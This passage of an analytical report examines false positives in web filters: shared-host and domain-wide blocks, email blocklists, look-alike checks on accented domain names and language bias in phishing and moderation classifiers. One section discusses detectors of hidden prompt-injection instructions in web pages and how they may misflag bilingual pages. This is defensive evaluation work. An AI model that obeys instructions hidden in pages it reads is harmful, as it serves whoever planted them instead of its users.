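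A second thread, *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning on two of my legitimate sites*, weakens the idea that the host is always to blame. Its writer had warnings on two sites with different designs and hosts, and could find nothing in common between them except the owner and the registrar account. The post does not give the domains' ages, so we can't tell whether newness played a part. The writer guessed that Apple groups domains by owner, and grouping of this kind is common. Spamhaus supports a proposed ICANN rule that would require a registrar that finds one malicious domain to check others linked to it, for instance by the same account, payment card or infrastructure. This is a sensible way to find criminals who buy domains in bulk, but when the first verdict is wrong, it can spread the mistake to everything else the owner has.

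Both threads describe what owners go through and give a reason to test the effects of age, host and owner separately, but neither gives any rates. The owners could not find out which signal had counted against them, so they had to guess at remedies. The second developer changed domains, which produced another new site for Safari to flag. In the other thread, a reply recommended using a well-known hosting service or trying things out first on "burner domain names". An honest owner who followed the second suggestion would be registering domains to use briefly and discard, which is the practice that leads filters to treat new domains as suspicious.

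## Checking sites that share a host or an address

If the theory on Apple's forum is right, Safari warned people away from two developers' sites because of other customers of the same hosting company. *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)* shows that the four domains used three different addresses on the company's network, so blocking one bad address could not have produced all four warnings. Apple would have had to block several addresses or distrust the whole network.

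Most small sites share a server's network address or a domain, such as Weebly's, with unrelated sites. An operator that finds phishing on one of them has to decide how much to block, and blocking the whole address or domain also blocks the other sites. Mail administrators faced this decision long before browser makers did.

### Email blocklists

When a mail server connects to a recipient's server to deliver a message, the recipient's server sees the sender's numerical address and can check it against a blocklist before accepting the message. The check is an ordinary domain-name lookup. For the address 192.0.2.25, the server reverses the numbers and looks up a name such as 25.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the name exists, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message or send it to spam.

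Checking the sending server's address is quick because the receiving server doesn't have to read the message. For the same reason, the check can't distinguish a bakery's order confirmation from a scam sent through the same machine. Many small businesses send mail through their web host's outgoing server, so one customer's spam can get every customer's mail blocked.

Some lists include whole ranges, such as the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. This stops a spammer who rents 20 of them from switching to another as soon as one is listed. It also puts pressure on the company that rents out the addresses, because its other customers will complain. Lists may include ranges of home connections because few people run a mail server at home, and mail that arrives directly from such an address often comes from an infected computer.

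If 20 of the 256 addresses send spam and small firms run honest mail servers on the other 236, 92% of the addresses in the range entry are harmless. A large mail service has whole ranges to itself, but a firm that rents one server shares its range with whichever customers the hosting company accepts, however carefully the firm runs its own server.

That explains why small mail servers are more exposed, but not how many innocent senders the lists block. A mail service could measure this by accepting a random sample of the messages it would have refused, putting them in a separate folder and asking recipients which ones they wanted.

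### Many visitors behind one address

Blocking an address can also affect people who are only browsing. The older numbering system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few for internet providers. Many therefore put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address, an arrangement called carrier-grade NAT. Subscribers don't choose it and usually don't know about it. The British telecoms regulator Ofcom warned in 2015 that a spam listing for such an address could end up "potentially affecting an entire subscriber base".

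In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed published measurements in *One IP address, many users*, a study by Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. They collected addresses whose use they could establish from public records, network measurements and VPN subscriptions. These included more than 200,000 addresses shared by a provider's subscribers, 180,000 used by VPNs and proxies, and nearly 900,000 not shared on a large scale. They then trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart by their traffic. It was right 98% of the time, and they applied it to traffic across Cloudflare's network.

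Cloudflare's bot detector labelled a median of 4.8% of requests as automated at shared addresses and 4.7% at other addresses. The averages differed more, at 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for the others, because some of the others carry only bot traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as the others. Rate limiting slows or refuses requests from an address that makes too many.

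Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is that so many people share each address. Suppose a website allows 100 requests a minute from each address. One person who makes 10 requests a minute will never reach the limit, but 50 such people sharing an address will make 500. The factor of three is also based on the number of addresses, and since each shared address serves many subscribers, the difference in the number of people affected is probably larger.

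The burden of false positives falls unevenly because North American and European organizations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. Giotsas and Fayed found that much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on address sharing. African providers also put more users behind each shared address than providers elsewhere do.

These findings concern visitors, not publishers, so they don't show that filters block more African websites. A customer in Lagos may have trouble opening a bakery's website even though no filter has flagged the bakery, and a Nigerian bakery may rent its web server in another country, where addresses are easier to get. The study's remedy is still useful for websites. Cloudflare identifies addresses shared by many users so that its security systems can treat them differently, and a web filter could do the same for domains shared by many site owners.

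### Why a filter blocks a whole domain

If Safe Browsing lists only badshop.example.com, the bakery at bakery.example.com is unaffected. If it lists example.com, Chrome warns about both.

The main argument for a wider blocklist entry, such as a whole domain, is speed. Suppose an attacker on a free host opens a new phishing subdomain every ten minutes, and a blocklist needs an hour to find each one. Six unlisted phishing pages will be online at any moment, no matter how many the list has caught. Blocking the domain stops all six, and the attacker has to find another host. An operator has to block at a level where a new identity costs the attacker money, which a new domain does and a new subdomain may not.

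The newer numbering system, IPv6, creates the same problem for lists of network addresses. One customer commonly receives about 18 billion billion addresses, so blocking them one at a time would be useless.

A wide block also gives the host a strong reason to screen new customers, which its existing customers can't do themselves. But it works by harming people who did nothing wrong, and a warning to the host might sometimes be enough. What happened at a small European host supports both sides.

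### statichost.eu

Statichost.eu hosts simple websites and used to give each one a subdomain. Its founder, Selin (2025), reports in *Google Safe Browsing incident* that a wave of phishing sites appeared there over a weekend in September 2025. Google then flagged the whole domain as deceptive for about six hours. Browsers that used Safe Browsing showed a warning on every customer's subdomain and on the company's own site. The block also affected some customers who used their own domains, though Selin doesn't explain how.

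Google explained the block in Search Console, its service for site owners, with a notice that reported phishing on the domain and listed the offending sites. Selin deleted them and asked for a review. Google lifted the block within a few hours.

Selin calls this a false positive, but that is doubtful for the domain as a whole, because it did host phishing. The false positives were the harmless sites on it. The quick deletions suggest that Selin would have acted on the list without a block. But the phishing sites had been online during the weekend and the company hadn't removed them, and Google couldn't know how fast an unfamiliar host would respond.

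### EasyWP

The hosting company Namecheap offers a service called EasyWP, whose subscribers can use their own domain or a free subdomain. Namecheap's *Google Caught Punishing EasyWP Users Yet Again* complains that Google flagged one customer's subdomain as possibly infected with malware, and that Chrome then blocked all the free subdomains. Customers with their own domains were unaffected. The company says this was the third such incident since January 2019.

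Namecheap says that it normally tells customers about infections and they fix them, but that Chrome blocked everyone before anyone could notice. It says the vast majority of the blocked sites were legitimate blogs or businesses, but it gives no count of the harmful ones and has a commercial interest in the dispute. It also claims, without evidence, that Google's crawlers are wrong about malware as often as they are right.

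The complaint still helps show who uses a shared domain. Namecheap offers the free subdomains to customers who haven't settled on a business name or need a temporary address while they build a site. A new bakery that starts this way has no reputation of its own and also depends on the reputation of strangers on the same domain. If it can afford its own domain, it avoids a block on the shared one but must pass the checks on new domains.

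EasyWP is also a paid service, so an attacker has to subscribe or break into a subscriber's site, which makes it harder to open many subdomains. This weakens the speed argument for blocking the whole domain, at least when only one site is infected.

### Immich

Immich is free software for storing photos on one's own server. Its developers create a temporary copy of the program for proposed changes to the code, and each copy had its own subdomain of immich.cloud. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, October 2025) described how Safe Browsing had flagged some of these copies. Browsers then warned about every site on immich.cloud, including the team's internal tools.

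Google said in its notice that the pages "attempt to trick users into doing something dangerous", and listed the copies' front pages and login pages as examples. The team replied that it owned the domain and all the subdomains and wasn't imitating anyone. Google cleared the domain after a day or two, but flagged it again as soon as the team created another copy. The team now plans to move the copies to a separate domain, immich.build, so that a new warning won't affect everything else.

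In this case the domain had no outside tenants, abusive or otherwise. If Rasmussen's account is correct, the original verdict was wrong, and applying it to the whole domain extended the error to other sites. Rasmussen suspects that Google mistook the copies for imitations of Immich's demonstration site. That would also fit the complaints from people who run Immich on their own domains, some of whom saw the same warning. Login pages look alike across installations of such a program, so a legitimate one can resemble a phishing copy. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* lists other self-hosted programs with this problem, including Jellyfin and Nextcloud.

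Google Cloud's *Web Risk advisory* describes in general terms how Google compiles its lists, using automatic algorithms and user feedback. None of the three owners reports that Google explained why a warning about particular pages covered the whole domain. Their accounts show that such warnings can occur, but not how often.

### Neocities and Bing

A host-wide block in a search engine can last much longer. Neocities gives people free personal websites on subdomains of neocities.org. In mid-2025 its founder, Kyle Drake, noticed that Microsoft's Bing had blocked the host completely, and he got this corrected. Bing blocked the host again in January 2026. According to Windows Central's *We recommend using search engines other than Bing*, the second block covered nearly 1.5 million sites.

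Bing also began to promote an unofficial copy of Neocities that asked visitors for a username and password. Drake feared it was a phishing site, and Bing lowered its ranking only after enough people complained. With the real site missing, a copy had little competition, so an operator that removes a popular host for quality or safety should check which sites take its place.

Drake could not get past the support chatbot and bought advertisements on Bing, hoping to reach a person. Microsoft removed some of the blocks after the news site Ars Technica contacted it. The company said the host had violated policies meant to keep low-quality content out of Bing, but would not identify the sites responsible, although Drake had offered to remove them.

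A harmless site can still be low quality, so some of these removals may not be false positives. But it seems unlikely that 1.5 million separately written websites all broke the same quality policy. A host judged as a whole also can't fix the problem if it isn't told which sites broke the policy.

When Windows Central tested Bing after the partial restoration, it found the Neocities front page but not individual sites or the blog where Drake had described the problem. Windows Report's *Microsoft Blocks 1.5M Neocities Sites on Bing, Founder Blasts AI Support System* says Neocities promised an update if Bing reversed its decision. Neither Microsoft nor Neocities appears to have announced a full restoration since. An owner on Neocities should assume that the site is still missing from Bing until a search shows otherwise.

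### Which services draw on Bing's index

A removal from Bing can also affect people who never use Bing. DuckDuckGo says that most of its traditional search results come from Bing and that Bing's removals carry over automatically. Yahoo seems to follow Bing too. In *Bing has deindexed / hidden our site?* (Bodell, 2026), a British health-training provider reports that its site had vanished from Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo while still ranking normally on Google. This is only one case, but a shared index would produce the same pattern.

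Bing's blocks may also affect AI assistants. Microsoft sells Web IQ, a service that finds current web pages for assistants to use in their answers. It powers both Copilot and ChatGPT, according to Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises*. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* says that Web IQ depends on Bing's years of crawling and its spam-detection signals. A site that Bing has removed could therefore be missing from Web IQ too, but Microsoft doesn't say whether Bing's blocks apply there.

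OpenAI says only that ChatGPT's search sometimes uses other providers. Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, examined ChatGPT's traffic in September 2026 and found that it used OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside sources. Bing appeared mainly in Deep Research, the mode for long investigations. Resoneo (2026), a search consultancy, examined 424 quick answers from free accounts. The results for questions about businesses, products and stable facts came entirely from OpenAI's index, while half the results for live information came from Google.

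These measurements don't contradict Microsoft, which doesn't say what share of ChatGPT's searches go through Web IQ. But they mean that a bakery could be visible in one version of ChatGPT and missing from another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that company and university accounts may send search queries to Bing, but healthcare accounts don't use Bing. An owner who tests only with a free account could wrongly conclude that being removed from Bing doesn't affect ChatGPT.

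| Service | Known connection to Bing | Would a removal from Bing carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | Supplies most traditional results | Yes, for those results |
| Yahoo | One owner's site was missing from both | Probably |
| Copilot | Uses Web IQ, which relies on Bing's crawling | Possibly; Microsoft does not say |
| ChatGPT, free account, quick answers | None found in Resoneo's sample | Probably not in most cases |
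| ChatGPT, Deep Research | Bing appears among the sources | Possibly |
| ChatGPT for Enterprise and Edu | May send queries to Bing | Possibly |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Does not use Bing | Not through Bing's search |

### The Public Suffix List

After the block, Selin began putting customers' sites on a different domain, statichost.page, and applied to add it to the Public Suffix List. The list is a public text file of domains under which other people can register names. It includes endings that registries run, such as .com and .co.uk, and domains whose owners asked to be included because they give subdomains to other people. Browsers use it, for example, to stop one customer's site from setting cookies for the others.

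A filter can use the same file to decide where one owner's responsibility ends. If the file has an entry for statichost.page, a filter that reads it treats bakery.statichost.page and badshop.statichost.page as separate sites, like bakery.com and badshop.com, so a verdict on one need not affect the other. Without the entry, the two look like parts of one site.

The list only supplies information, so an operator can still block the whole suffix. An entry doesn't prevent blocks on a network address, and it can't distinguish between customers whose pages sit in folders of one site, such as example.com/bakery. A program applies a new entry only after updating its copy of the list. The host has to apply for the entry, so a tenant whose host hasn't applied can only ask it to or switch hosts.

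An entry on the list wouldn't suit Immich either. The list is for domains whose owners give out subdomains to other people, and all the names under immich.cloud belong to one team. Moving the test copies to another domain is a better solution, and any business that keeps test pages on its shop's domain could do the same.

Judging each subdomain separately can also hurt harmless tenants. A new bakery's site on a respected host may lose the benefit of the host's long history and look like any other unknown site. An attacker's new subdomain also starts with a clean record. Operators could reduce both problems by treating the host's record as one piece of evidence about a new tenant and giving it less weight as the tenant builds its own.

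### Comparing a host-wide block with single blocks

To judge whether a host-wide block does more good than harm, an operator can first check what the filter blocks now. Once the filter has blocked one tenant, the operator opens several unrelated subdomains on the same host and a few customers' own domains hosted there. If only the blocked tenant's subdomain fails, the blocklist entry is narrow. If all the subdomains fail but the customers' own domains open, the entry probably covers the shared domain. If the customers' own domains fail too, the filter may be blocking the network address, or those sites may load files from the blocked domain.

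The tester then counts the harmful and harmless tenants. A random sample is a good start, and some hosts make it easy to draw. Neocities, for instance, lists its sites in a public gallery and counted 1,674,200 of them in July 2026. But harmful tenants may be too rare for a small sample. If there were 2,000 on a host of that size, a sample of 3,000 sites would contain only three or four. The operator should add the tenants its filter has already caught and any takedown records the host will share.

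The table compares this large host with a small one that attackers have overrun. All the counts of harmful tenants are invented. Blocking single subdomains is assumed to catch 80% of the harmful tenants and block none of the harmless ones.

| | Large host | Overrun host |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tenants | 2,000 | 120 |
| Harmless tenants | 1,672,200 | 80 |
| Harmful tenants that single blocks miss | 400 | 24 |
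| Harmless tenants that a host-wide block stops | 1,672,200 | 80 |
| Harmless tenants blocked for each extra harmful one stopped | about 4,200 | about 3 |

If *b* is the base rate among the tenants and *t* the share of harmful tenants that single blocks catch, the last row is

(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *t*)).

A host-wide block makes sense only if stopping the extra harmful sites prevents more damage than wrongly blocking the harmless ones causes. Suppose the operator considers a missed phishing site 100 times as bad as a wrong block. If single blocks catch 80% of harmful tenants (*t* = 80%), the operator should block the whole host only when more than about 4.8% of its tenants are harmful. The large host is far below that level, and the overrun host is far above it. Faster detection strengthens the case for single blocks. If single blocks caught 95% of the harmful tenants on the large host, a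 host-wide block would wrongly block about 16,700 harmless tenants for each extra harmful one it stopped.

The answer also depends on whether the operator counts tenants or visits, since attackers send out links in bulk while many personal sites have few visitors. Suppose the 2,000 harmful tenants receive 10% of all visits to the large host, and blocks on individual tenants stop 80% of those visits. A host-wide block would then stop the remaining 2% of visits, but also the 90% that go to harmless sites. That is 45 harmless visits for each harmful one, compared with about 4,200 harmless tenants for each harmful one. The operator should calculate both ratios, because counting only visits makes the wide block much easier to justify when most of the owners it harms have few visitors.

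The test should also include a block that covers only recent tenants. The phishing sites at statichost.eu arrived over one weekend, so a temporary block on subdomains that first appeared that weekend might have stopped them without affecting older customers. Suppose that 95% of the 400 missed harmful tenants on the large host opened during the past week, along with 6,000 harmless ones. Blocking only that week's subdomains would stop 380 harmful tenants but also block about 16 harmless ones for each. Those harmless tenants would be new and looking for their first visitors, so the operator should lift the block from each site as soon as it has checked it.

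## Checking sites in other languages and scripts

A filter may treat a bakery's site differently because its pages are in Polish or its name is in Cyrillic, even if the site has an old domain, steady traffic and a respected host. A classifier that handles a language badly can block harmless pages in that language or miss attacks in it. Many studies measure only one of these errors, so a finding that a filter is "worse in Hindi" could mean either.

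The few phishing tests that report false positives by language mostly found more of them outside English. They cover web pages in 2015 and translated emails in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of an AI assistant. Studies of content moderation and of filters for training data help explain what could go wrong, but they apply to assistants only by analogy.

### How a classifier scores an address

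Some filters evaluate a page's address before its content. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) describes one that checks links in emails. Its first model turns each address into 30 numbers and uses them to estimate the probability of phishing.

The model uses a character score more than any other number. The team counted how often each character occurs in Cisco Umbrella's list of the million most popular domains, which contains about 21 million characters. The score measures how closely an address matches those frequencies. A table built from the same list gives legitimacy ratings for 1,319 domain endings. The model consists of decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers. The character score is used in 15.5% of the tests and the rating of the ending in another 12%.

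Both scores measure what is common among popular domains, not what is safe. Suppose one ending has 100,000 popular domains and 5% of all its domains are malicious, while another has 500 popular domains and 1% of all its domains are malicious. A table built from a popularity list will favour the first. Country endings could score poorly for this reason, even though Interisle's figures suggest they are safer than average.

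Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that addresses in Latin script dominate their training data and that names in other scripts are underrepresented. They also describe a model that classified plain google.com as phishing because most of the addresses in its training data began with "www". A Cyrillic name differs from the usual pattern much more than an address without "www" does.

The team doesn't report error rates by script, so the size of any bias is unknown. When a user submits a link for scanning, the system ignores the first model by setting its score to zero, and relies on threat lists and a second stage. But the second stage includes another character model, trained mostly on the same addresses.

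### Names with accents or other alphabets

The domain name system originally allowed only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Since 2003, a standard for internationalized domain names has let people register names with accents or in other alphabets. Software converts these names into an encoded form that uses only the original characters and starts with "xn--". Afnic, the registry for .fr, gives the example of potamochère.fr, which becomes xn--potamochre-66a.fr.

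A filter that processes the encoded form of a name gets a much stranger string than the one a person sees. The table compares two encoded names with the same names in plain Latin letters. The encoded names come from a talk by Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen (2019) on their paper *Funny Accents*. Entropy measures how varied a name's characters are, and it tends to be high in randomly generated names.

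| Name | Form the filter reads | Characters | Hyphens | Digits | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koeln | koeln | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| köln | xn--kln-sna | 11 | 3 | 0 | 2.59 |
| yandex | yandex | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 |
| яндекс | xn--d1acpjx3f | 13 | 2 | 2 | 3.39 |

Ismail and colleagues' model uses an address's length, hyphens, digits and entropy. If phishing addresses in its training data tend to be long and random-looking, the encoding alone will make a legitimate Russian domain name look worse on several of these measures.

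The second-stage character model avoids this problem by decoding the name first. The team describes no such step for the first model, which works on the raw address. But decoding alone is not enough, because the decoded name contains letters that hardly appear in the model's training data. The model must also be trained on harmless examples in those scripts.

### Look-alike checks that catch honest names

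Filters have good reason to treat domain names with non-Latin characters as suspicious. *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself* (2020) gives the example of an address that looks like apple.com but starts with a Cyrillic "а". Its encoded form is xn--pple-43d.com, but a person reading the decoded name could hardly tell it from the real one.

One common defence against phishing is to compare each domain name with a list of famous ones. The system that Ismail and colleagues describe does this before running its models. It lets through the 10,000 most popular domains. If any other name is a single-character edit away from one of them, the system calls the site phishing and can skip the remaining stages.

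That rule catches the false apple.com if the system decodes the name first. But if nestle.com is among the 10,000, the rule would also catch nestlé.com, even though the company spells its name with the accent. The rule doesn't check who owns the two domains or which came first.

Le Pochat and colleagues measured how often accented versions of popular domain names are legitimate. They looked for accented words in the front-page titles of a million popular domains, which gave them 15,276 accented versions that the owners might want. Of these, 3,189 were registered. At least half of the registered names belonged to the owner of the original domain, and another 9% probably did. About 35% belonged to someone else, mostly people holding the names for resale or advertising.

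In 2018, none of the 3,189 names was on the Safe Browsing, PhishTank, Spamhaus or SURBL blocklists. VirusTotal showed detections for five, from at most three of 67 scanners, and these seemed to rest on outdated information. Some of the names may still have been unsafe, because blocklists miss many phishing sites on imitation domains, and the team did find one name running a survey scam. But a filter that blocked all the names would have been wrong about at least half of them.

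Names that imitate the biggest brands, by contrast, rarely belong to the brand's owner. Le Pochat and colleagues cite a 2018 count by another research team, which found 1,516 look-alikes of the 1,000 most popular sites among 1.4 million registered internationalized names. Only 4.8% of the look-alikes belonged to the brand's owner. Resemblance is therefore strong evidence against a name when the brand is spelled without an accent, but weak evidence when the brand has one. The look-alikes were also only about 0.1% of the internationalized names, so distrusting every name that starts with "xn--" would be a bad rule.

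A filter can recognize many of the legitimate names with simple checks. About half of the accented names with a working website redirected visitors to the original domain, and a shared security certificate or network address can also reveal a common owner. It also helps to check whether a single word mixes alphabets, as the false apple.com does with Cyrillic and Latin letters, while köln, nestlé and яндекс each use only one. This check misses imitations written entirely in Cyrillic, and some legitimate names mix scripts, so it works better as one piece of evidence than as a reason to block.

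### Phishing tests that report errors by language

*Know Your Phish* (2015) is the largest and oldest of these tests on web pages. The paper trained a classifier on 4,531 harmless English pages and 1,036 phishing pages. The classifier used features such as the address, the page's popularity, and whether the same words appeared in its title, text and links, but no vocabulary from any language. The paper then tested it on harmless pages in six languages.

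| Language | Harmless pages tested | False positive rate | Share of flags that were correct | The same share with 100,000 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100,000 | 0.05% | 96% | 96% |
| French | 10,000 | 0.36% | 97% | 76% |
| German | 10,000 | 0.22% | 98% | 84% |
| Italian | 10,000 | 0.21% | 98% | 85% |
| Portuguese | 10,000 | 0.40% | 97% | 74% |
| Spanish | 10,000 | 0.21% | 98% | 85% |

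The classifier was four to eight times as likely to flag a harmless page in the other languages as in English, although the team presented the low rates in every language as evidence that the method is language-independent. With 21 or more errors in each group of 10,000, chance can't explain the gap.

The fourth column hides the gap and makes English look worst because the team mixed the same 1,216 phishing pages with 100,000 harmless pages in English but only 10,000 in each other language. The other languages therefore had fewer harmless pages to flag by mistake. The last column corrects for this by assuming the same number of harmless pages in every language. An operator comparing languages should look at false positive rates, or at least check that the test sets have the same mix of phishing and harmless pages.

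Language may not fully explain the gap. The team did not match the pages on popularity, which the classifier used as a feature, or remove broken pages from the test sets. The test used the same phishing pages for every language, so it doesn't show whether the classifier missed more attacks in some languages. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, and phishing detection has changed a great deal since 2015.

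*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test that used language models and covered other scripts. The researchers translated 170 harmless emails and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, then asked three models to classify each version. The table shows the share of harmless emails that each model classified as phishing.

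| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged four of the 170 harmless emails in English and 52 in Bangla. An operator that tested only in English would have chosen it because it had by far the fewest false positives of the three models, but GPT-4o had fewer in the other languages. GPT-4o's increase, from 17 in English to between 22 and 24 in the other languages, is small enough to be due to chance.

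The error here is mainly over-blocking. Every model caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in each language, though nine emails are too few to reveal a moderate difference in missed attacks. When Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested the detector PhishLang, it made the opposite error, missing 118 phishing sites in Japanese, Spanish, German and Italian.

The translation may have caused some of the false alarms. In two of their three prompts, Hasan and colleagues told the model to look for grammatical errors or irregularities, which machine translation can introduce. An email that an American company wrote for its customers may also look odd in Bangla. A real message from a Bangladeshi shop might cause fewer false alarms, or it might cause more because it contains local expressions and company names that the model doesn't recognize. All three models are now old, so the rates can't be applied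 to current assistants, but they do show that a good result in English doesn't guarantee a good one in another language.

### Prompt-injection detectors and pages in two languages

AI assistants also check pages for hidden instructions, but there is less evidence on how these checks perform across languages. *MIPIAD* (2026) describes multilingual detection of such instructions as underexplored and tests its own detector only in English and Bangla.

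Chen and colleagues tested prompt-injection detectors on page pairs in dozens of languages. They report false positive rates by page format but not by language. Rates for each language could be calculated from the existing labels, but for many languages they would be too imprecise to use. The table shows the highest false positive rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if a detector flagged none of the clean pages.

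| Page language | Clean pages in the test | Highest plausible rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,206 | 0.04% |
| Russian | 748 | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 557 | 0.5% |
| Arabic | 93 | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 82 | 3.6% |
| Bengali | 13 | 21% |
| Swahili | 1 | 95% |

More than three-quarters of the test pages are at least partly in English, so a detector could do badly on Hindi pages without much effect on its overall score.

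A detector trained on the collection might also wrongly flag bilingual pages. In 24% of the pairs, the hidden instruction shares no language with the page around it, and most often it is an English instruction on a page in another language. The detector could learn from these pairs that a switch into English is suspicious. It might then flag a Warsaw bakery's page because it explains in English how tourists can order. About 17% of the pages carry more than one language label, which should give the detector some harmless examples of mixing, but nobody has reported whether that is enough to prevent such errors.

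*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a detector of AI-written text that wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The detector's designers had set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a standard collection of human writing, so even the English rate was well above what they intended. Both rates are somewhat too high because the study counts any AI text in its control pages as a false positive. Detecting AI text is a different task from detecting attacks, but the gap between the two rates is a good reason to test bilingual pages separately.

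### Why a model makes more mistakes in some languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter for prompts that users send to AI systems, gives the clearest account of one cause of false positives in other scripts. The developers translated their harmful examples into other languages but left the harmless ones in English, so the early model learned that text in a non-Latin script was probably harmful. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

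A model trained only on English made the opposite error when the developers tested it. It missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones, because its training data had no harmful examples in those languages. Both errors came from unbalanced data, so the developers translated harmful and harmless examples together. A web filter could easily make the first error if its developers collected phishing pages from all over the world but took their harmless pages from an English-heavy list of popular sites, because a foreign language would then be a sign of phishing in the training data.

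Balanced data is harder to produce for languages with few speakers online. The *HaloGuard* developers used a second model to check whether translations preserved the meaning of harmful prompts. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. Another provider's translations into Yoruba often turned into repeated words. A developer who relied on such tools without consulting a speaker of the language could throw away good examples and keep bad ones.

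How a model divides text can also matter. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and common English words are often a single token. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) explains that some detectors of AI writing fail on Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek text partly because the model splits it into more fragments, which makes its probability estimates less stable. Czech and Polish, which use many accents, have the same problem. This explanation applies to detectors that rely on such estimates, so a web filter that works differently may not be affected in this way.

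One possible remedy is to translate everything into one language before checking it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which describes another filter for users' prompts, takes this approach and reports false positive rates below 2.1% in every language tested. But *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety. Translation can also damage other clues on a web page, such as a match between a shop's name and its domain. An operator that translates pages should therefore test the whole process on pages that local people wrote, because a test on translated English pages will hide these losses.

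### What content moderation adds

Social media companies have made similar decisions in many languages for years. In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how the company handled posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, and had more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. An inaccurate classifier can block too much, but having no classifier lets more harm through, so a language with few wrong blocks may have little protection.

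The review also found that posts in Palestinian Arabic might have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. In another case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss the mosque in Jerusalem. A web filter that looks for dangerous words could make the same mistake with a harmless shop or charity whose name contains such a word, especially if nobody who speaks the language checks the list.

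The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua in a series of reports in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers, who relied largely on interviews and surveys, describe companies with little training data in these languages, moderators who have to judge dialects they don't speak, and users who mix languages in ways that automated systems handle poorly. Such evidence is good for finding causes, but it can't show how many harmless posts the companies removed.

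The effect of language on false positives is hard to isolate, as a measurement from October 2026 shows. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those written in English, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. All the wrongly flagged texts originally written in Ukrainian were deliberately difficult ones that differed from a harmful text by only a small edit. The researchers also translated the English texts, including the difficult ones, into Ukrainian, and the service wrongly flagged only 0.8% of these translations.

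The researchers therefore think that the difficulty of the texts explains the higher rate better than the language does. But in the email test, translating the same messages made them much more likely to be flagged. The two tests used different systems, tasks and languages, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that filters block more in any language other than English. The vendor lists Ukrainian as a beta language and doesn't mention Surzhyk. It publishes no false positive rates for the six kinds of harm in the test, so an operator that buys such a service has to measure those rates itself.

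### Filters that choose training data

AI developers also filter the web when they collect text to train language models. The best-known studies of whose pages these filters remove are now dated, but they show that a filter can affect people unequally even when all the pages are in English.

Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web text, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Its creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. The researchers estimated each document's dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It had also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

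In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of quality classifier that OpenAI had used to select text for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. It had learned to favour text that resembled the examples of good writing chosen to train it, much as a phishing classifier may favour pages that resemble popular sites.

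The consequences for a site owner are different. A bakery whose page is missing from a training collection loses no orders that day, and an assistant can still find the page through search. The filters also target obscenity or poor writing rather than danger. But both teams used a method that carries over, comparing removal rates between groups of authors instead of reporting only how much text the filter removed.

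### An audit that matches sites across languages

An audit of an AI assistant could combine the strengths of these tests. The tester would first pair harmless English sites with harmless sites in each other language, matching them by type, domain age, traffic and host. For example, a three-year-old Hindi bakery site with 500 visitors a month would be paired with an English bakery site of about the same age and traffic on the same website builder. The sites should be of the same type because a bank's login page is more likely to be flagged than a menu.

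The sites have to be real and local, because an audit that uses translated English pages will measure how the assistant handles translations. Speakers of each language should confirm that the sites are harmless, using the same standard of evidence everywhere, such as an entry in a business register. Several people should judge each site, since speakers can disagree with the labels in a test. When Zhao and colleagues had native speakers check labels assigned by language models, the average agreement was 82%.

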